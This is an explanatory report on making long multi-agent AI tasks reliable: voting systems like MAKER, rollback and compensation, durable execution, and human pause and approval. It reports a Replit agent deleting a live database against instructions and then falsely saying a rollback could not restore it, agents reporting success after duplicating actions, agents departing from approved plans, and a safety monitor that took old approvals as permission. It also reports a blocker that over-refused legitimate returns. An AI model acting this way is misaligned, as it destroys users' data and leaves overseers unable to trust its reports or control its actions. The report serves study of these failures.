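MAKER, a system from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, combines very small steps with a vote on each one. Its designers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) names three ingredients: one step per agent, voting, and "red-flagging", which means discarding suspect replies. They fit together as follows:

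1. The harness gives a new agent the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The agent replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. If the reply is too long or badly formatted, the harness discards it and asks for another.
4. The harness collects replies from further copies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes to the next agent, which sees nothing of the earlier discussion.

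To find the chance of success, let p be the probability that one reply is right, and suppose that all wrong replies agree with one another. This is the worst case, because it concentrates the opposing votes. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so this ratio is also the odds that the right answer wins. Its chance of winning is therefore

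1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote, which happens with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The table applies the formula to a model that gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Wrong steps expected | Whole task succeeds | Average replies per step |
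|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Almost never | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Almost never | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 takes a third more replies and turns a task that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds.

### Why the steps have to be small

At 99% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of replies grows as s ln s. Copies can vote on a step at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

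Larger subtasks lose this advantage because the vote compares whole replies. If each agent handles m steps, its reply supports the right answer only if all m steps are right. MAKER's designers assume that the strongest rival is a reply with one particular step wrong. A reply then counts for one side or the other with probability pᵐ⁻¹, and the harness has wasted the rest. That probability shrinks exponentially as m grows. For the same 1,048,575 moves, 99% accuracy per move and 99% overall success, the amount of work changes like this:

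| Steps per agent | Work compared with one step per agent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 2 times |
| 500 | 113 times |
| 1,000 | About 17,000 times |

Subtasks of a few dozen steps are practical here because each step is easy. At 90% accuracy per step, an agent with 40 steps would produce a usable vote only about once in 61 attempts.

### The million-step run

For the full puzzle, the team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Tests on single steps had suggested it would finish the task more cheaply than the other commercial models they tried, including stronger ones. The team required a lead of three votes and discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

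Most steps finished after the first three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18 rounds. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some copies mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They chose the same wrong move but gave two different resulting positions, which split their votes. Asking for the resulting position as well as the move probably helped the right answer win. A few lines of ordinary code would also have rejected the wrong move, since it put a larger disk on a smaller one.

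Discarding suspect replies, meaning those that were too long or badly formatted, had little effect on the average error rate because there were few of them. About one short reply in a thousand was wrong, but the rate reached about 10% among replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, in which the model often argued in circles. Discarding had a larger effect on shared errors, where the first two votes on a step were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on one or two steps at most in the whole run. It happened on many more when the harness accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, and on far fewer when it discarded both.

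One perfect run can't establish how often further runs would succeed. Zero errors in 1,048,575 votes is consistent with a true error rate of up to about three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, only one run in 20 would be perfect. The number of undecided steps fell from round to round about as quickly as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence of high reliability.

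### Steps that most copies get wrong

Under the formula, voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting a step right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. One such step is enough to make a long task fail, however reliable the other steps are.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row of 2n + 1 cells by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. As with MAKER, the prompt contained the winning strategy and the model did one step at a time. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

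| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call, no vote | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One step per call, lead of three votes | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Most steps had almost no errors, but from n = 12, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new board incorrectly, leaving out one checker from a long row of red ones. Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help too, though they did not test it. Their voting method also left out MAKER's red-flagging, but they doubt that including it would have made the method succeed, since a model can make the same mistake in a short, well-formatted reply.

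The paper's own method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context on difficult steps. It first asks several copies of the model for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks copies to write out the next eight steps, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards any series that contradicts the moves already made, then holds a vote on the step in question. A step that the model gets wrong at the start of a series is often easier for it in the middle of one. For instance, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step at n = 15 right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two steps earlier.

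The extra context greatly increases token use. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per solution with LEAD and 1.5 million with ordinary voting. LEAD also relies on disagreement to reveal a difficult step, but on the largest boards, copies of GPT-5.2 and of Alibaba's Qwen3 often agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-round votes from 17 and 16 to 70 to make this rare.

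These results are strong evidence that voting is not a complete defence against errors. Voting failed on a handful of steps even though the puzzle was regular, the strategy was correct and the run was thousands of times shorter than MAKER's. The results do little to weaken the case for small steps, since doing one step at a time generally worked better than writing out the whole solution in one reply.

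### How many independent votes there are

Hard steps are an extreme case of a wider problem. Copies of one model have the same training and see the same prompt, so they tend to fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 paper, gives the standard formula for the effect. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) considers N voters who are each right with probability p, and whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

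p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With independent voters, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so if ρ is 0.1, 15 votes are equivalent to about six, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than ten. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found that votes settle within a few dozen samples, and that further samples only increase the model's confidence in its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

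Even a small overlap in the copies' failures matters over a million steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models shared failure as a floor on the error rate that voting can't get below. In its simplest example, the floor is ρε, where ε is the error rate of a single copy. If ε is 1%, a system that aims to finish 1,048,575 steps with 99% probability needs a floor of about one in 100 million, so ρ can be no more than about one in a million. MAKER had a lower ε, but this still explains why its designers focused so much on the few steps where copies failed together.

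The evidence is mixed on whether it would help to have different models vote instead. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested struggled with largely different steps, which suggests that a mixed group would do better. On legal questions, the mistakes overlapped much more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that those which answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the gap comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. That does not explain the 87% figure as easily, which suggests that an attractive wrong answer can mislead models from different companies.

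MAKER's designers expected shared errors to cause some trouble, and they propose rewording the prompt for each copy, adding small random changes to it, or mixing different models. Rewording may help when an odd detail of the prompt has confused the model, as seems to have happened at step 10,241, but it can't supply an ability or fact that every copy lacks.

*The Six Sigma Agent*, which applies a similar scheme to business tasks, assumes that different random seeds make errors independent. When copies fail too often for a vote to help, it recommends splitting the step further or using a stronger model. The checkers puzzle shows that further splitting can fail. Pushkin and Abbé separated choosing a move from updating the board, with 32 votes on each, and found that updating the board alone was about as unreliable as the two together. They had no obvious way to divide the board update further.

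*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) shows how errors in a network of small, cross-checked subtasks can shrink almost to zero, and gives MAKER as an example of that structure. Its model covers agents and checkers that fail to answer, but not those that confidently give wrong answers. MAKER's copies at least vote without seeing one another's replies, whereas agents that talk to each other can also spread mistakes. Where available, tests that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as ordinary code or mathematical proof checkers, avoid much of the problem of confident mistakes.

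### Work without fixed steps or exact answers

The Towers of Hanoi run also had the advantage that the team supplied the strategy, so no agent had to decide what the steps were. Another advantage was that each step had one right answer, which the harness could compare character by character. Cognizant describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan and says the next things to divide up are idea generation, planning and verification.

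The team has begun to let agents choose the steps. In a small experiment on multiplying long numbers, some copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split the problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each half. More copies then solved the smallest pieces and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This shows that voting can work for splitting a problem as well as for solving the steps. But multiplication has an exact answer and well-known ways to divide it, so the experiment is little evidence that the method would work for planning a project.

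Later work has found tasks that are hard to divide. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) broke down five kinds of task and tested them on models from very small to very large. On four, small models scored about as well as large ones once ordinary software had taken over part of the work. On the fifth, naming an unlabelled shape from a description of its features, small models scored between 67% and 89%, and only the strongest reached 100%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a guarantee for step-by-step work that applies only if, from every correct state, the model has some chance of producing a correct next state that passes the check. The paper warns that open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks, and tasks where nobody can say whether a single step is right may not meet this condition.

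Bookkeeping falls somewhere in between. Anchan and Sen had a model reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time, with some steps depending on much earlier ones. They compared a single agent with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and passed on a short summary. They predicted that the chain would do better on ledgers longer than about ten steps, based on separate measurements of how accuracy fell as the context filled up and how much information each summary lost. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. The agents did not vote, so the result supports splitting a less tidy task into small pieces but does not show that voting would have caught the remaining errors.

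In the invoice job, assigning tax codes would suit MAKER well. The company may have used free-text product descriptions, which take some judgement to interpret, but each invoice line has one correct code from a fixed list, and the harness can compare codes exactly. Converting the dates would suit it less well. If no copy has the old system's date order, most may make the same mistake as the script, and requiring a larger lead in votes would only make the wrong date more certain to win. Once an agent has the order, a short script can convert every record without any votes.

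The reminders raise Christiano's problem of many good answers. Ten copies could write ten different acceptable emails, so the vote would have to be on something narrower, such as whether the customer owes money and how much. The vote also has to come before any email goes out. In the puzzle, the harness discarded losing replies, which were only text, but a later vote could not undo an email that a copy had already sent.

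## Undoing what a failed subtask has done

Voting and local repair cannot undo an action that has already affected the outside world, so supporters of reversible effects want the harness to record each action with a way to reverse it. Most of their methods come from database engineering, which has dealt with half-finished work since the 1970s.

### Transactions inside transactions

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If a bank transfer fails after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the database restores the first account. Nested transactions extend this idea to a tree. In the scheme that Eliot Moss described in a 1981 doctoral thesis at MIT, a transaction can start subtransactions, which follow these rules:

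- If a subtransaction fails, the database reverses its changes and those of everything below it. The parent carries on and can try something else.
- If a subtransaction succeeds, its changes pass to the parent, and nothing outside the parent can see them yet.
- The changes become permanent only when the outermost transaction succeeds.

These rules suit a decomposition tree. If the date subtask failed, its changes would be undone without affecting the tax codes, and if the whole conversion failed, all its changes would be undone together. But the database must lock provisional data until the outermost transaction ends. The invoice job might take hours, and staff couldn't use the locked records during that time. The email service isn't part of the database, so it would send each reminder immediately.

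### The domino effect

Agents that save their own checkpoints avoid long locks but can force each other to roll back. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, described this domino effect in 1975. Suppose the date and currency subagents work through the invoices in batches and exchange results as they go:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both subagents start |
| 10:05 | The date subagent sends a batch of dates |
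| 10:10 | The currency subagent saves a checkpoint |
| 10:15 | The currency subagent sends back a list of dates that have no exchange rate |
| 10:20 | The date subagent saves a checkpoint |
| 10:25 | The date subagent sends a second batch |
| 10:30 | The currency subagent saves a checkpoint |
| 10:35 | The date subagent fails |

The date subagent returns to its 10:20 checkpoint, which cancels the batch it sent at 10:25. The currency subagent had received that batch before its 10:30 checkpoint, so it must go back to its 10:10 checkpoint. This cancels the list it sent at 10:15, so the date subagent must go back to the start, at 10:00. That cancels the first batch too, so the currency subagent also returns to the start, and the three checkpoints have saved no work.

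Randell's remedy was the "conversation", a group of processes that all save a checkpoint on entry, exchange messages only with each other, and leave together once each has passed a test. If one fails, they all return to the entry point but no further. In a nested task plan, this means saving a checkpoint for a whole branch at once. The conversion branch suits this because its subtasks share data, while the import needs only the finished result.

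### A saga for the invoice import

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for jobs too long to run as one transaction. A saga divides the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ. If a step fails after the first j steps have succeeded, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

The system no longer has to lock everything until the end, but other people and programs can see and use the results of early steps before the job finishes.

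In the invoice job, exporting and converting the records only creates files in the agents' workspace. A saga for the rest might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock the invoices in the old system | Unlock them |
| 2 | Import the records into the new system | Delete the imported records |
| 3 | Email reminders to customers who owe money | Email a correction to everyone who got a reminder |
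| 4 | Post the monthly totals to the company's accounts | Post entries that cancel them |

The first three steps succeed. The fourth fails because the swapped dates have moved invoices between months, and the accounting software rejects totals that differ from those already in its books. The software rejects the whole posting, so step 4 leaves nothing to reverse. The harness then runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, which send the corrections, delete the imported records and unlock the old invoices.

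The corrections must go out before the harness deletes the imported records, because they use names and amounts from those records. The harness must also delete the new invoices before it unlocks the old ones. Otherwise, staff could change an invoice in one system while the other still held a live copy.

Deleting the records works well. If the import gave each record a batch number, the harness can find exactly those records and return the new system to its earlier state. The correction email can't take back the reminder, so customers end up with two emails. If a customer has paid early, the payment refers to an invoice that C₂ is about to delete. Someone must move or refund the payment first, and a compensation written in advance may not include that step.

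Swapping steps 3 and 4 would have made the posting fail before any email went out, leaving only the lock and the import to reverse. A saga is therefore safer when the steps that are hardest to undo come last.

Undoing the whole saga also discards good work, since about 64% of the imported dates were right. Local repair would correct the wrong records in place, but the orchestrator would have to identify them, while a full rollback needs only the list of completed steps.

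### How agent systems choose what to undo

A programmer can write a saga's compensations in advance because the steps are fixed. An agent chooses its steps while it works, so it needs another source of compensations. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to plans made by language models, such as travel bookings. *Robust Agent Compensation* (RAC; Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) adds a recovery layer to existing agents. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan et al., 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud systems. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) checks whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it.

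| System | Source of the undo action | When the system steps in | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A model pairs each planned step with a compensation | After a step fails or a check rejects its result | The plan, the compensations and their inputs |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's description or a model | After retries and alternatives have failed | Alternatives, and any compensation that nobody has written down |
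| STRATUS | A record of the earlier state | When a repair makes the system's health worse | The diagnosis and the repair, but not the undo |
| POLAR | Relations between tools that a person has written | Before the action | Nothing at the moment of the check |

SagaLLM keeps a record outside the model's context of the data, each operation's inputs and outputs, and the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, it uses those dependencies to find the hotel and train bookings that relied on the flight, cancels them and replans that part of the trip. In an example from Chang and Geng, DeepSeek R1 replanned a wedding trip after a traffic alert at 1:00 pm and sent a driver to the airport, although the driver had been there since 12:40. An agent that relies on its own memory and misremembers its past actions in this way can't work out what to reverse.

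RAC also logs every tool call. After an error, it retries if the failure looks temporary and then asks a model for another way to do the step. If both fail, it reverses all the logged actions, starting with the latest. It looks for each compensation first in the developer's settings and then in the tool's description, where "book flight" might be paired with "cancel flight". If it finds none, it asks a model.

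If the model finds none either, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing text, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC could treat the reminders as harmless unless a developer had listed the correction as the compensation for sending them. RAC also reverses everything in the log, so a failure in the reminder branch would undo a sound import too.

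STRATUS carries out repairs in transactions of up to 20 commands. Before each transaction, it saves the state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. It keeps the changes if the system is still running and the score is no higher than before. Otherwise, an undo agent follows a fixed procedure to restore the recorded states in reverse order.

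In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. By induction, severity between transactions never exceeds its starting level. The proof requires that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo restores the exact earlier state. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

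This guarantee covers only what the score measures. The swapped invoice dates would not trigger an alert, so such a system would keep them.

POLAR gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. Actions with an exact inverse score near 1. Those with a partial remedy, such as a cancellation that incurs a fee, score lower, and those with an uncontrolled outside effect score 0. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. It would probably allow the invoice import and block the reminders. A high score only predicts that the undo will work, since POLAR doesn't test it.

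### Test results

The SagaLLM paper gives little evidence of how often its compensations succeed. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four language models planning problems and explained how SagaLLM's records and checks would correct the resulting schedules, but they reported no success rates. Perera and colleagues later compared SagaLLM with RAC using Gemini 2.5 Flash. SagaLLM's published code did not run, so they modified it first. The table shows success rates on simulated customer-service tasks.

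| Tasks | Agent without a recovery system | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

A run also counts as a success in these rates if the agent correctly stops and hands the customer to a person. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM fully completed 2% of runs, while RAC completed 99%.

In the test most like the invoice saga, agents had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the agents without a recovery system in none. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that undoing even two bookings was unreliable. RAC relied on a model to find the compensations in this test, so the result is weak evidence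 of how it would do with compensations written by a developer.

Compensation can also go badly wrong when replanning is unlimited. In a scheduling task with permanently broken machines, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on tokens and replanning. The system replanned ten times, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before aborting. If the task had involved real bookings or payments, each compensation would have been another action on an outside system.

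STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many cloud failures as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Its designers credit its ability to undo a bad repair and try another. *SREGym* (2026) tested STRATUS with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it fixed 78.5% or 61.1% of failures, depending on whether the test added unrelated noise. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the ability to undo repairs contributed.

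The evidence for POLAR is weaker. Kang and colleagues tested it with six small and medium-sized models on three types of customer-service task, and average scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks. In retail, the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked its attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, although a return can be what the customer wants. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that blocked almost every change gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The gains may therefore come from blocking changes in general rather than from identifying which ones are reversible.

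### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform, wrongly told a user that a rollback could not restore data it had deleted. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. It then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin tried a rollback despite what the agent had told him, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

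Lemkin recovered the data because the platform had kept a copy that the agent had not destroyed. If he had believed the agent, he would not have used the rollback. A recovery system should therefore let people see and restore saved states without going through the agent that caused the damage.

### Resuming after a crash

If the process running an agent crashes but the work so far is sound, durable execution lets the agent continue without starting the task again. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then waits three weeks for delivery. The software running the agent records the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the software reruns the program from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating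 the completed steps.

The record must include the model's replies. If the system queried the model again, it might get a different next step, and the rest of the record would no longer match. Durable execution keeps the plan as it was, even if circumstances change while the agent waits for approval.

Suppose the invoice import crashes while creating record 601. If the billing system had created the record but the harness had not yet logged it, the harness will create it again when it restarts. Logging the step before making the call could instead cause the harness to skip a record that was never created. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) explains that durable execution can therefore guarantee only that an outside call happens at least once.

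An idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request, prevents a retry from repeating an action if the outside service supports it. The service stores each key, and if it receives the same one again, it returns the first result. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) recommends building the key from the run, the step's position in the plan and the tool's name. A retry then has the same key even if the model words the request differently.

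A corrected action needs a new key. Some payment services reject an old key if the details of the request have changed, so the harness could not import record 601 again with a corrected date under its original key. The harness has to distinguish between retrying an action and replacing it with a corrected one.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults such as lost replies. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

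| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request timed out but was still in progress | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Checking doesn't help while a request is still in progress, and Li proves that no checking strategy can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T when the original request has failed for good, which means it must resend the request within that time. Now suppose the original is only slow and takes effect after a delay δ. If results take up to λ to become visible, every check made before δ + λ gives the same answer in both cases. Whenever δ is greater than T + λ, the agent will therefore resend the request, and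 both requests will take effect.

Waiting before checking helps only if the wait is long enough. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a wait based on a one-hour maximum still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Letting agents attach a key to every action that changed something cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. A harness could prevent both mistakes by assigning the keys itself.

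Agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so their reports are unreliable for finding duplicates. Keys don't prevent or correct wrong actions. For example, with a key, the harness would import an invoice with a swapped date exactly once, but it wouldn't fix the date.

### Limits of reversal

Some actions have no inverse. Refusing them, as STRATUS does, would prevent the invoice job from sending any reminders. Delaying them is often more practical. If the harness held the reminders in an outbox for a day, it could still cancel them while later checks ran. The delay would have prevented the wrong emails in the saga above, but it doesn't suit urgent messages.

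Undoing one agent's work can damage another's when both have changed the same data. Suppose the date subagent edits the date column of the invoice file and the tax-code subagent then edits another column. Restoring the file to its state before the date change would also erase the new tax codes. The harness could restore only the date column if it had recorded each change separately.

STRATUS avoids such conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which gives up the speed of parallel work. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) lets agents work in parallel but locks shared data while one of them is using it. It also tracks dependencies, so that after a failure it rolls back or replans only the steps that relied on the failed one. Locks prevent simultaneous edits, but they don't help if an error is found after other agents have built on the result.

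Undoing a coding agent's edits can revert too much or too little. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding tool Aider who lost their own unsaved work when they undid a bad edit. A user of another tool, Kilo Code, found that its revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

Checkpoints also take time and storage. In 1974, John Young derived a rule for how often to save them. If saving takes time C and failures occur on average every M, the best interval is approximately

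√(2 × C × M).

With one failure per 100 steps and a checkpoint that takes half as long as a step, the agent should save every 10 steps. Saving and repeating lost work then add about 10% to the running time. If each checkpoint copies a whole database and takes as long as eight steps, the best interval is 40 steps and the added time is about 40%. Saving only what has changed therefore shortens a long job considerably.

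Young's rule assumes that someone notices each failure immediately. The invoice error could go unnoticed through several checkpoints, so the latest one would contain the wrong dates. The harness would need to keep older checkpoints too, and restoring one would discard more good work.

### How often agents can recover

Rollback is rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works, mainly on agents that keep information between sessions, and found that 27 offered any form of rollback. Some of these only restore an agent's memory or reverse a partly finished workflow, and even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

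Products offer more ways to recover, but few public reports describe a full recovery. Hapuarachchi collected 128 reports of recovery features in real use, covering crashes, retries, approvals and other safeguards as well as undo. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the other 10 were unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in 1 of 27. Most of the evidence came from public issue trackers, where people mainly write about problems, so the true success rates are probably higher.

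None of the 38 coding tools and other agent platforms in the study offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Some research systems did, including RAC, which Hapuarachchi helped design, but the study found no reports of anyone using their recovery features in real work. Most products instead try to prevent harmful effects by running agents in isolated environments or asking a person to approve risky actions.

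## Letting people pause, edit and resume part of a plan

People often know things that no agent does. For example, an accountant who has used the old billing system for years knows that it writes dates with the day before the month. Supporters of human intervention want such a person to be able to step in at any subtask. Each subtask has a goal, inputs and a result, so the accountant can judge the date conversion from a few examples without reading a log of every action. Pausing only that subtask also limits the disruption, because unrelated subtasks can continue.

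*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends showing an agent's actions grouped under goals and subgoals, and letting users step in at those points. It argues that a chronological log records what an agent did, but users have to work out which part of their request each action served.

### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | When it happens | Example in the invoice job |
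|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Before any subtask runs | Add a subtask that reads the old system's date settings |
| Approving an action | Just before the action | Approve the list of reminders |
| Interrupting a subtask | While it runs | Pause the import and correct the date rule |
| Taking over and handing back | While the agent waits | Log in to the billing system, then let the import continue |

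Editing a plan is easiest before anything has run, because there is nothing to undo. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that shows the plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a scientist's working document, where either the scientist or the agent can do each step.

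Agreeing on a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from users' Reddit posts, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved.

An approval step can let a person edit an action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents. For some actions, the person only confirms, but for others the agent returns control so that the person can change the details or add information before the action runs.

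Interrupting a subtask lets people deal with problems they didn't foresee when editing the plan. In Magentic-UI, users can pause the agent at any time to explain something, change later steps or use its web browser themselves.

After a person takes over, the agent may resume with an outdated picture of the situation. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on two robots collecting rubbish. When a robot failed to find or grasp an object, an operator did the job by remote control and then described the outcome in words, such as that a towel was now on top of the other robot. The model used that description to plan its next actions. In this small test, the robots made more progress with this help than without it.

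### Pausing and resuming a subtask

A pause can fail in several ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes control that returns to the user too late, agents that carry on after an interruption, and results that users can't undo or correct. A sound pause has seven steps:

1. The subagent reaches a safe point, where no action is half finished.
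2. The harness saves the state of the branch, including any outside request that has had no reply.
3. It shows the person the subtask's goal, inputs, results and effects so far.
4. The person makes a change, and the harness records it in the plan.
5. The harness follows the dependencies to find the results, actions and approvals that the change makes invalid.
6. It checks whether files, databases or outside services have changed during the pause.
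7. The subagents redo the invalid work and continue with the rest.

Suppose the company has ten invoices for every day of the year, or 3,650 in all. After the import has created the 900 records for January to March, the accountant notices a wrong date in the new system and pauses the import. No reminders have gone out yet.

The import subagent finishes the record it is writing before it pauses, because a record without an amount would be harder to repair than one with a wrong date. The harness also holds the reminders because they use the same dates. This assumes that the pause reaches every subagent involved, and ensuring that is a separate problem.

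The screen should show the original date, 03/04/2026, beside the result, 4 March 2026, and the rule that produced it. The accountant writes that the day comes first. The harness stores this correction as an input to the date subtask, because a subagent with its own context wouldn't see a remark made to the orchestrator. A trial run of the new rule changes 1,320 dates and leaves 2,330 unchanged. The accountant can check some of the changes in case the correction is wrong.

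Of the 900 imported records, 330 have wrong dates, which the harness needs to correct in the new system. The other 990 wrong dates are still only in the file, so the import can use the corrected ones. If one invoice in ten is in a foreign currency, the currency subagent also needs to look up about 132 exchange rates again.

During a two-hour pause, a colleague might correct some dates by hand, or a customer might pay. So before the harness changes a record, it compares the current version with the saved one. If someone else has edited the record, the harness asks the accountant what to do. It then restarts the date and currency subagents with fresh contexts that don't contain the old rule, and the import continues with April.

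A long pause also keeps the invoices in the old system locked. The harness could unlock them during the pause, but it would then have to check the old system for changes too.

### Stale approvals

Suppose the accountant approved a list of 400 reminders before the pause. Correcting the dates changes the list, so the approval no longer applies. The harness can detect this by storing each approval with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the recipients, amounts and wording. If the new list has a different fingerprint, the harness requests approval again.

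Models tend to treat old approvals as covering new actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in which a language model reviews risky actions in place of the user. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

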